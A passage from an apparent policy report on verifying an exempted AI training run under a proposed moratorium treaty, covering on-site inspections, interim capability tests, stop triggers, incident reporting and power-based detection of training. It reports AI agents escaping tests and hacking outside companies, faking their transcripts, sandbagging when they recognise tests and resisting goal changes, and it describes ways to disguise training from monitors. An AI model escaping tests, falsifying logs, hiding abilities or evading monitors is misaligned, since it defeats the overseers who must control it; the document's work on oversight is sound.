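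These rules suit a stock of chips better than a run in progress. If one percent of the example cluster's chips failed, technicians would have to replace 41, and 14 days is almost a third of the run. The developer should therefore keep registered spares on site. But ten spare servers with eight chips each could do 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 45 days at 40% utilization, which is more than the draft's post-training limit, so the spares should stay unplugged and sealed until an inspector is present to watch them being installed.

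The register also does not show which chips an exempted run uses or who can give them instructions. The table shows what the developer might add for the example run, assuming it uses 512 servers in 128 racks.

| Item | In the register | Added for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Location of the cluster | Floor plan of the hall, with doors, power lines and cable routes |
| Chips | 4,096 H100s with serial numbers | Rack and position of each server; ten sealed spares |
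| Other computers | Not required | Storage and office machines in the hall, with their purpose |
| Network | Connections between the chips | Every switch and cable, every link to the outside, and all unused ports |
| Staff | Not required | Everyone with physical or remote access, and their roles |
| Dates | Not required | Installation, start, maintenance and end; what the chips do before and after |

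The staff list has to include people with remote access, because an engineer in another city can start a job on the cluster without entering the building. The developer should confirm the whole declaration on the first and last days of the run rather than wait for the next update of the register.

### Design information for nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has collected similar declarations since the 1970s. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state describes each nuclear plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator will account for that material. The IAEA uses this "design information" to decide where to take measurements and put cameras and seals. Its inspectors visit the plant to confirm that it matches the description. If a state considers some of the information especially sensitive, the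 IAEA must be prepared to study it on the state's premises.

States originally had to provide the information about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's board called on states to provide it as soon as they decided to build a plant. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2007, and did not reveal its underground enrichment plant at Fordow until 2009, after years of construction. Iran argued that the old deadline applied, while the IAEA maintained that Iran could not abandon the new one on its own.

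The 180 days in the timetable for the example run should be enough for an existing data centre already in the register. For a new one, the developer should declare the design when it decides to build, so that inspectors can see the cable routes before builders close the walls. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. A single exit for network cables and visible cabling could make a data centre much easier to inspect.

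### Counting the chips

The main inspection would fit between day −60, when the complete declaration is due, and day −30, when the authority decides. Opening servers later would interrupt the run.

Inspectors should first verify the identity of the company's representatives. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, describes a case in which a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The report recommends that the company provide the names and credentials of all its representatives in advance, and that inspectors check them on arrival. Inspectors should then match serial numbers to the records, check the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

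For an exempted run, inspectors need to check more than the random sample of expected chips that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. One eight-chip server could do 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in 45 days, which is above the reporting threshold, so inspectors need to notice if even one is missing. To have a 95% chance of doing so, they would have to check 487 of the 512 servers, so they might as well check them all. At two minutes per server, four pairs of inspectors could scan every label in about half a day.

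A label does not prove what is inside a server, however. The developer could put an empty case in the rack and use its chips elsewhere. To rule this out, all the servers could run an agreed test program at the same time, so that no server could do the work of another. The developer could also put newer chips in servers labelled as H100s. If the chips in nine servers were twice as fast as declared, they would provide an extra 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to open 144 randomly chosen servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine. At half an hour per server, the same four pairs of inspectors would need two or three days.

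The developer's own technicians should open the servers while the inspectors watch. This also addresses much of the worry about sabotage, because no inspector would touch the hardware.

### Cables, ports and logs

The example cluster might have 4,096 cables from servers to network switches and several thousand more between switches. Inspectors could not trace all of them by hand in a reasonable time. Switches can report which device is at the other end of each cable, so inspectors could compare those reports with the declared plan and trace a random sample. They should, however, trace every cable that leaves the hall. A single undeclared cable running at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster, could carry the finished 140-gigabyte model out of the building in 45 seconds.

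Tracing the exits also makes it possible to monitor them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of all traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The paper does not deal with undeclared computers, and a second cable would bypass the recording, so the method works only if someone has inspected the building.

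Inspectors would then put numbered seals on unused network ports and on doors that should stay shut. A broken seal shows that somebody may have used a port, though the seal cannot prevent it. The IAEA relies heavily on seals and cameras, and Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Technicians will sometimes need a sealed port for a repair, so an inspector should be available at any hour to remove and replace the seal.

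Inspectors can look for contradictions in the logs of jobs, repairs and entries to the hall, and can compare the logs with power and chip measurements. If the repair log records 30 replaced chips but the serial numbers show that 38 were replaced, the developer has to explain the other eight. A developer that keeps logs in an unusual format should have to supply any equipment and explanations inspectors need to interpret them. The United States and Russia had the same duty under START I, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 1994, for the recordings of missile test data they exchanged.

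### Interviews and leaving the site

Inspectors should choose whom to interview from the staff list and ask several people the same questions separately. For example, a night technician and a network engineer should give the same date for the cluster's last shutdown. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but are unsure how effective they would be, because people involved in a violation might be able to lie undetected. To prevent misconduct, the MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews about restricted research. If that practice extended to data centre staff, an employee might have to accuse the state in front of one of its officials. The draft's separate whistleblower channel, which covers false declarations and offers asylum, would be safer for that employee.

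Article IV bars inspectors from removing electronic storage devices or data from the facility. Read literally, this would stop them from taking even a list of serial numbers. The missing annex should allow a short paper report, signed by both sides, that lists the counts, the seal numbers and any discrepancies.

Under the 1976 protocol on peaceful nuclear explosions, the host's staff took photographs at the inspectors' request, using instant cameras that the inspecting side supplied. Each side received a copy, and the cameras stayed in secure storage between uses. This was a good solution because inspectors could document a broken seal without being free to photograph everything else in the room.

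### Managed access

Under managed access, the host can hide things that inspectors do not need to see, but it must still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this approach for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation.

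Suppose the example hall contains a locked cabinet that the developer says holds a bank's records. Inspectors need to know whether the cabinet contains AI chips, but they do not need to read the records. The developer could cover the screens and open the door, or let the inspectors trace the cables and measure the power. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load, so a cabinet that draws a steady 100 watts is not doing much training.

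The 1976 protocol denied inspectors access to the inside of the canister holding the explosive, to its design documents and to the firing equipment. But the host could not put design documents where they would get in the inspectors' way. A similar rule would stop a developer from putting secret diagrams on the wall of a hall and then closing the whole hall to inspectors.

Companies will still worry about espionage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest AI clusters, and perhaps checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. That limit would be sensible for ordinary data centres but would leave too much unchecked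 at an exempted site, where nine altered servers could matter.

Theft is a more specific danger, because a memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold the whole example model. The 1976 protocol gave inspectors diplomatic immunity, which protected them and their baggage from most searches. States would therefore have to agree in advance that inspectors go through a scanner whenever they enter or leave the hall but keep their immunity elsewhere.

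### Sensitive sites and surprise inspections

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows sites to be treated differently. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, though they concede that states might see it as unfair.

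It would also give a state a reason to put an exempted run in a military data centre. The nuclear treaties dealt with a similar problem by counting every explosion at a weapons test site as a weapons test. By the same logic, an exempted run should take place only at a site that accepts full inspection, since training a medical model, for example, has no obvious need for a military building.

The draft's challenge inspections are a weak substitute for regular access. The 2025 text requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Article X in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority, so no single state could block an inspection in a council of three or more. Both versions give the host 24 hours to grant access, but the example cluster could exceed the post-training limit in 17 hours.

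Uppsala University (2026) argues that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. For an exempted run, it would be simpler to make unrestricted visits to the declared hall a condition of the exemption. Challenge inspections would then be mainly for undeclared sites.

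Under the 2025 text, both American and Chinese inspectors would be at the example site. Rivals have often inspected each other before. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In multilateral agreements, they did so in 53% of cases, and a treaty body or an outside organisation did the rest. Inspectors from institutions generally had access to broader areas, which is a reason to include the authority's own staff in the team.

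### Instruments that neither side trusts

Inspectors will not want to rely on the developer's power meters, and the developer will fear that meters from a rival state contain transmitters. The 1976 protocol dealt with the same problem for the equipment that measured an explosion's yield:

1. At least 150 days before crews began placing the explosives, the inspecting side lent the host a complete set of the equipment with its technical details, so that the host could study it.
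2. At least 35 days before placement, the inspecting side delivered two more identical sets in sealed containers.
3. The host chose one set for the inspectors to use, added its own seals and took it to the site. It could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion.
4. Each set had two recorders that ran at the same time. Afterwards both sides received copies of the data, and an agreed process of chance decided which recorder the inspectors took home.

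The inspecting side could not know which of the two sets the host would examine. If it hid a transmitter in one, the host had an even chance of examining that set, and if it hid transmitters in both, the host was certain to examine a set that contained one. The host could not easily tamper with the set in use, because that set arrived under the inspecting side's seals and stayed in the inspectors' custody or in agreed storage.

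For the example run, inspectors could bring 256 power meters for the 128 racks and let the developer choose one from each pair to examine. Bringing 20 spares and letting the developer examine any 20 meters would be cheaper. But if only one of the 148 meters contained a transmitter, the chance of examining it would fall from 50% to about 14%. Pairing is worth the extra cost for a few complex instruments, such as a recorder on the outside link, but less so for simple meters.

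The two countries never used this procedure under the 1976 protocol, which did not take effect. It also works only if the host can recognise a hidden device. A secret function inside a modern chip may be very hard to find, especially if the host has to return the equipment intact, as the protocol required. The treaty should therefore let the developer destroy the instruments it examines. Article IV would forbid inspectors to take a recorder home, so they would have to analyse its data on site or agree on exactly what they could copy.

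### Feasibility, cost and the supply of inspectors

Most feasibility studies rate inspections among the verification methods closest to being ready for use. Ansari calls them "currently deployable" and reports that Barnett and colleagues found no technological hurdle to periodic visits, while Wasil and colleagues thought that some more research was needed but no breakthrough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that checks of chip numbers and identities could be ready in less than a year, and joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre in less than two. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states that made a serious effort could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

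These ratings mostly measure whether inspectors could do the work, not whether states would let them in, and they apply to fairly simple inspections. Ansari cites a study by Brundage and colleagues in which the highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues did not consider that level feasible yet.

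Ansari's main reservation is that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If a team leaves on day 10 and returns on day 20, the cluster may have spent a night training something else, with every chip still in place when the team returns. Cameras and seals can show that the hardware did not move, but not what it computed.

A permanent team would reduce the gaps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Twelve people could keep one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at the example site around the clock. If each cost $1,500 a day for 60 days, the total would be about $1.1 million. That is less than 1% of the price of the chips, at the 2025 prices given by Scher and colleagues, but perhaps a tenth of the cost of renting them for the run. Under the 1976 protocol, the inspecting side paid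 its own travel and living expenses. Charging the developer seems fairer here because it asked for the exception, as long as the fee goes to the authority and does not depend on what the inspectors find.

Inspectors are also in short supply. IAPS notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has limited resources for the volume of goods it controls, and that there is no system for accrediting private auditors to help. Exempted runs alone would not need many inspectors. If there were 20 runs a year, each with 12 inspectors for two months, they would take 40 full-time posts, before allowing for training and leave. Ordinary data centres would need far more, since the MIRI draft requires continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster.

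The authority would need people who know large clusters well. Most of them work for the companies it would inspect, but a moratorium would put some of them out of work. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The authority could hire AI engineers for much the same reason, provided they did not inspect their former employers.

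## Interim capability reports and orders to stop

The MIRI draft limits compute rather than capabilities because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. An exempted run exceeds that limit, and inspectors can't learn the model's capabilities by counting chips, so the authority would have to assess them as the run proceeds. Testers would examine checkpoints, and the developer would report the results.

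### How to test a checkpoint

The developer copies a checkpoint to a separate server, submits its hash and tests the copy while the cluster goes on training. A checkpoint from pre-training only continues text, so testers show it some worked examples or briefly fine-tune it to answer questions. They can then give it multiple-choice questions or long tasks with software tools, or ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it. Testing takes little computing, so the main constraint is staff time. Generating 100 million tokens of answers would take the example model about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what its cluster does in a day.

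Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies run "lighter-touch" tests during development and make a full assessment at least before putting a model on the market. The Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests at least 20 business days for most full tests. In those four weeks, the example run would do 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 60% of its total. Interim tests therefore have to be quick and largely automated, unless the run pauses for a month.

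The MIRI draft requires the state to hand over checkpoints on request but bars inspectors from taking data out of the facility. The authority could follow both rules by testing the checkpoints on site. The test server should have no outside network connection, because models have broken out of several recent tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a similar test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

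### When to test

Models tend to improve by roughly similar steps each time their training compute doubles, so it is natural to test at each doubling. Starting at 10^23 FLOP, the example run would have six tests, the last at 3.2 × 10^24, because the next doubling, at 6.4 × 10^24, would come just after the run ends. But the first three tests would all fall in the first three days, when the model is still weak. The sixth would fall on day 23, when half the training would remain, with no further test.

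Six weekly tests starting on day 6 would be better. The first would come just before the run passes the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues do not expect models below that limit to be dangerous with current methods, so this test would mainly provide a baseline. The last would fall on day 41, shortly before post-training.

Slow test results would undo much of the benefit of interim testing. The run uses 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so a week's wait would allow another 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, almost as much as the ban allows for an entire run. Two days seems a reasonable limit for reporting results. The run would still use 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, but pausing for two days at every test would add 12 days to a 45-day run.

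### What an interim report should contain

The Code has a good list of what companies must report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market. It includes all relevant test results, how the company ran and scored the tests, comparisons with human performance where possible, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An interim report needs the same information much earlier, along with the compute used so far and any incidents. The following figures are invented to show what the developer of the example run might report for the day-27 test.

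| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Day 27, 06:00; hash attached |
| Compute so far | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 60% of the approved total |
| Tests | Ten, with version numbers; the authority chose four of them that morning |
| Effort to draw out abilities | 20 attempts per task; up to 50,000 tokens per attempt; search and programming tools; six hours of fine-tuning; 120 staff hours |
| Results | Virology laboratory questions: 41%, give or take 4 points; 36% on day 20; specialists average 60%. Other scores attached |
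| Samples | 300 random transcripts per test; the rest on request |
| Incidents | One: the model tried to reach a blocked network address; log attached |
| Known weaknesses | The cyber test crashed twice, so the model attempted only 31 of 40 tasks |

A score is hard to interpret without the entry on effort. A model that can solve a task one time in ten will probably fail a single attempt, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. A developer that wanted a low score could allow one attempt, withhold tools and report the result truthfully. The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and to test it under the conditions in which others will use it. For the example run, that would mean giving the model the same search tools that hospitals plan to connect to it.

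### Triggers fixed in advance

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the authority pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the authority considers it safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome", so the authority could respond to an ability that nobody thought to put on a list. But a developer could not tell in advance what would end its run, and a rival government could find something worrying in almost any good model.

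The pause order may also fail because Article III lets each member of the Executive Council veto the authority's decisions. The United States could block an order against an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese run. A stop trigger, which is a result fixed in advance that obliges the developer to halt, would avoid this. Both powers would already have accepted the halt as a condition of the exemption, so it would take effect without a new decision.

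The Code of Practice has something similar, but its "trigger points" are occasions for testing, not reasons to stop. Companies must set their own measurable levels of risk based on a model's abilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may continue development only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable. If it is too high, the specific steps in the Code are to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The Code does not explicitly require the company to halt training. It would probably not apply to the example run, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

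Companies put these levels in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. They can rewrite these frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, asserts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. The developer of an exempted run should not be able to change a stop trigger after seeing the test results.

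ARI's August 2026 proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the US government set minimum standards for these frameworks. Each would have to include thresholds based on a model's behaviour or test results, and specify when the developer notifies the government and the conditions for stopping development. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they settled it.

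The proposal also includes regular filings, modelled on public companies' reports to American financial regulators. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. But these filings cover only how far AI has automated the developer's own research, including how much computing AI systems use to work autonomously and how much of their output people check. They do not cover test results for a model in training. The deadlines would also be too long for the example run, which could begin and end between two quarterly filings. Four business days can be six calendar days with a weekend, in which time the cluster would do 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

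For the example run, the exemption might require a halt if any of these happened:

- The model scores 50% or more on a sealed set of virology laboratory questions.
- It breaks into a practice network without human help.
- It tries to disable its monitoring or escape from the test server.
- It does better at general programming than a level the developer has justified for a medical model.
- Any required result is more than two days late.

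The authority should keep the virology questions secret, because the developer could otherwise train the model on them or remove just enough data to pass. The 50% level is set below the specialists' 60% because the model continues to improve while testers mark its answers, and because the testers may not have drawn out everything it can do. The Code asks companies to add a safety margin for the same reasons. The programming trigger is a check on the purpose of the run, and the authority could adjust it if the developer showed that medical data analysis needed more programming skill than expected.

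The authority should still have an open-ended power to order a stop when something unexpected happens. It could give written reasons within a day, and the two states could agree in the exemption not to veto a short pause.

### False alarms

Strict triggers will sometimes stop a harmless run. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing its trigger. If the developer runs ten independent tests on a harmless checkpoint, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over six rounds of testing, it would be about 95%. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because successive checkpoints are similar and the same test errors tend to recur, but a needless stop would still be likely.

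Raising every trigger would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. A two-step response would be better. After a bad score, the developer would pause and repeat the test with new questions, and only a second bad score would lead to a full stop. If the errors were independent, the chance of a needless full stop would fall to 2.5% in each round and 14% over the whole run. The run would have about three false alarms on average, so if each repeat took a day, the pauses would add about three days.

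Repeating the test also gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If one test would catch such a model 80% of the time, two in a row would both catch it only 64% of the time. An expert should therefore review the answers before training resumes, even after a good second score. An attempt to escape from the test server should lead directly to a full stop, because a better result the next day would not change what the model did.

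### Models that recognise tests

Interim tests rely on a model behaving much the same when it is being tested as it does at other times. But a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it (known as sandbagging). Companies that follow the Code must use test methods that reduce this risk. Suppose the day-27 checkpoint attacks fewer practice networks than the day-20 checkpoint, but mentions more often that it is being tested. It could have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

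An interim report should state how often the model mentioned being tested and give separate results for those transcripts, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Transcripts may also be false. Some of OpenAI's agents successfully faked theirs in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The test server should therefore keep its own log of the model's actions, in a form the model cannot alter.

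The Code lists a model's harmful resistance to changes in its goals as a possible source of risk. A model with this tendency might hide an ability if it expected a high score to end the run or change its training.

The Code's minimum of five samples per test would rarely reveal such reasoning. If it appeared in 1% of transcripts, five random samples would have a 5% chance of including an example. The example report therefore includes 300, which would raise the chance to 95%. Testers can also fine-tune a checkpoint on correct answers, as the Code suggests, to bring out an ability it may be hiding.

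### Abilities that appear after post-training

An accurate interim test can still be a poor predictor of the finished model's capabilities. Reasoning training in particular can raise some scores sharply. A model that fails a laboratory planning task on day 41 might pass it on day 44, after a few days of practice at working through problems.

The developer can get some warning from a trial, in which it puts a copy of the day-27 checkpoint through a shortened version of the planned post-training and then tests it. A trial of 10^22 FLOP would take the whole cluster less than two hours, but the full post-training might use 40 times as much compute if it lasted three days, so a good trial result would not justify skipping later tests. The trial would also make the copy more capable than the original checkpoint, so the developer would have to declare the copy and keep it on the test server.

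Weekly tests are too infrequent during post-training, so the developer should test daily and after each change in method, such as a switch from training on example answers to reinforcement learning. Because three days of post-training could easily produce the most capable version of the model, the authority may prefer to pause the run on day 41 and review all earlier results before post-training begins.

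### Stopping a release and stopping a run

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. It announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

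The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of bad results. But after cancelling a release, the company can still use the model internally or train it further. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Stopping the example run on day 27 would prevent the remaining 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, though the checkpoint from that day would remain and could still be dangerous.

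Jackson also notes that OpenAI had recently paused model development over similar concerns, which is closer to a stop order. However, the company made those decisions itself and could presumably reverse them. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision.

When a stop trigger applies, the developer of the example run should save a checkpoint and halt within an hour, during which the cluster would do about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The halt should cover every copy of the weights, because staff could otherwise send the latest checkpoint to another site and begin post-training there. Inspectors would seal the stored copies and confirm that the chips had stopped or moved to other declared work.

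The authority would then need a deadline, perhaps ten days, for deciding whether to let the run continue, return it to an earlier checkpoint with different data, or end it. ARI proposes an emergency order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The automatic lapse is a sensible protection where training is legal unless the government objects. Under a moratorium, however, the halt should continue if the authority misses its deadline, because a large run is illegal without the authority's permission. The developer should be able to appeal against the delay, as the website version of the MIRI draft allows when initial approvals are delayed.

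### Reporting incidents

Some dangerous events will happen between tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
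| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are manageable for a model already on the market, but in five days the example cluster would do 7 × 10^23 FLOP, possibly training the model that had just attacked someone.

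The Act also may not cover incidents during training. Herbosch explains that its definition of a serious incident applies to AI systems, roughly meaning models set up for a particular use, and that legislators didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damaged no equipment might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

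A second problem is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reads this exclusion as covering pre-training and post-training. On that reading, the developer would not have to report anything from the example run. Some lawyers argue instead that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, even though enforcement has to wait until its launch. The Code covers the whole life of a model, including the period before release, but signing it is voluntary.

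OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The attack involved both the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for a duty to report. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from tests.

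California's law requires companies to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers physical injury. LawAI, a legal research group that also carries Herbosch's article, recommends requiring reports of certain events whether or not they cause harm, including unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general models, including those still in training.

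This approach would suit an exempted run because an engineer can recognise such an event without deciding how much it raises the risk of a catastrophe. The developer should report it within a day, even if the cause is still unknown, and should also report near misses, such as an escape attempt that the test server blocked. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and an exemption should include the same rule. The developer should also keep the incident records for five years, as the Code requires, instead of deleting them after day 410 with the rest of the run's logs. If a similar model misbehaves three years later, investigators will want to know whether anyone had seen the behaviour before.

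## Checking declared compute against power and chip measurements

The interim report for day 27 of the example run gives a total of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP so far. That figure comes from the developer's own software. To confirm it, inspectors need to measure what the chips are doing, because counting chips and checking seals doesn't show how much computation they have done. Power use and network traffic both provide information about a cluster's activity, since every arithmetic operation uses electricity and chips training one model together constantly exchange data.

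### The instruments and who controls them

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Reading these counters once a second adds almost no overhead and does not reveal the model or its data. But the developer controls the software that reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the developer could report invented numbers or replay readings from an earlier, permitted job. The paper proposes a probe that belongs to the inspectors and clamps around a chip's power cables.

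| Instrument | What it measures | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Power, temperature, clock, memory and traffic of each chip | The developer | Software can falsify the readings |
| Current probe | Current to one chip, up to millions of times a second | Inspectors | A large cluster needs many probes and constant access |
| Rack or building meter | Total power of many machines | Inspectors | Cooling and other equipment blur the reading |
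| Network tap | Data on a cable | Inspectors, using a design that both sides can check | Needs development; records data, not arithmetic |

The best place for a power meter depends on how much precision inspectors need. As Baker and colleagues explain, a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but inspectors would have to estimate how much power went to cooling, network switches and ordinary processors. Precise readings for each chip might require changes to thousands of servers. In either case, inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

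*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring network traffic with passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre without any electronics. The developer can watch everything the inspectors' device sends out, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would later check a random sample of the recorded traffic. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device does not exist yet, though a small team could probably build a demonstration version in a few months. It could help catch the results of a secret job leaving the building, but it would not measure how much the chips had computed.

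### Telling training from other work

Most experiments so far have tested only whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine chip counters once a second on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. They made 1,404 recordings of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads (which run a finished model) and 19 workloads unrelated to AI, such as cryptocurrency mining. A table in the paper lists only 16 of the unrelated workloads. Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else.

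Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had not seen that kind of disguise before. A classifier that had learned from one data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one that had learned from a consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. All these results assume that the developer cannot alter the counters.

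Gargiulo and Kulp did not need that assumption because they used an external probe. They measured the current to a single H200 chip 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight models, in inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the weights, because it then mostly waits for memory and draws less current.

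Another 680 recordings were of training disguised in four ways. Each disguise was tested on a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be a serious problem for a developer trying to finish a large run before anyone noticed.

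In simulations, a meter on the building's power supply can also detect training. In a large run, the chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

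The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Existing meters may be much slower, so inspectors would probably have to install their own. In a trial with the cloud company Nebius, rack meters reported every 20 seconds or every minute, according to *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026).

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 288 five-minute recordings in a day would also produce about three false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's recordings into one test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result.

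They also tested five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm:

- a program that carried out every step of training and then discarded the result
- a program that calculated how the weights should change, without changing them
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- the cycle of a chip's own power controller
- inference requests that arrived in regular waves

Three classifiers labeled all five loads as training in at least 97% of the recordings. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because a program that uses only power data cannot distinguish two loads with the same power pattern. An alarm therefore justifies asking questions but does not prove a violation.

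When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. The newer studies have begun to measure this, but they used one real chip or a simulated building, not a working cluster of thousands of chips.

### Matching the work to the declaration

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies methods of verification and enforcement, distinguishes catching prohibited work as it runs from auditing a declared run. Training is expected at an exempted site, so a classifier that correctly detects training there does not show that the model, timing and amount of compute match the declaration.

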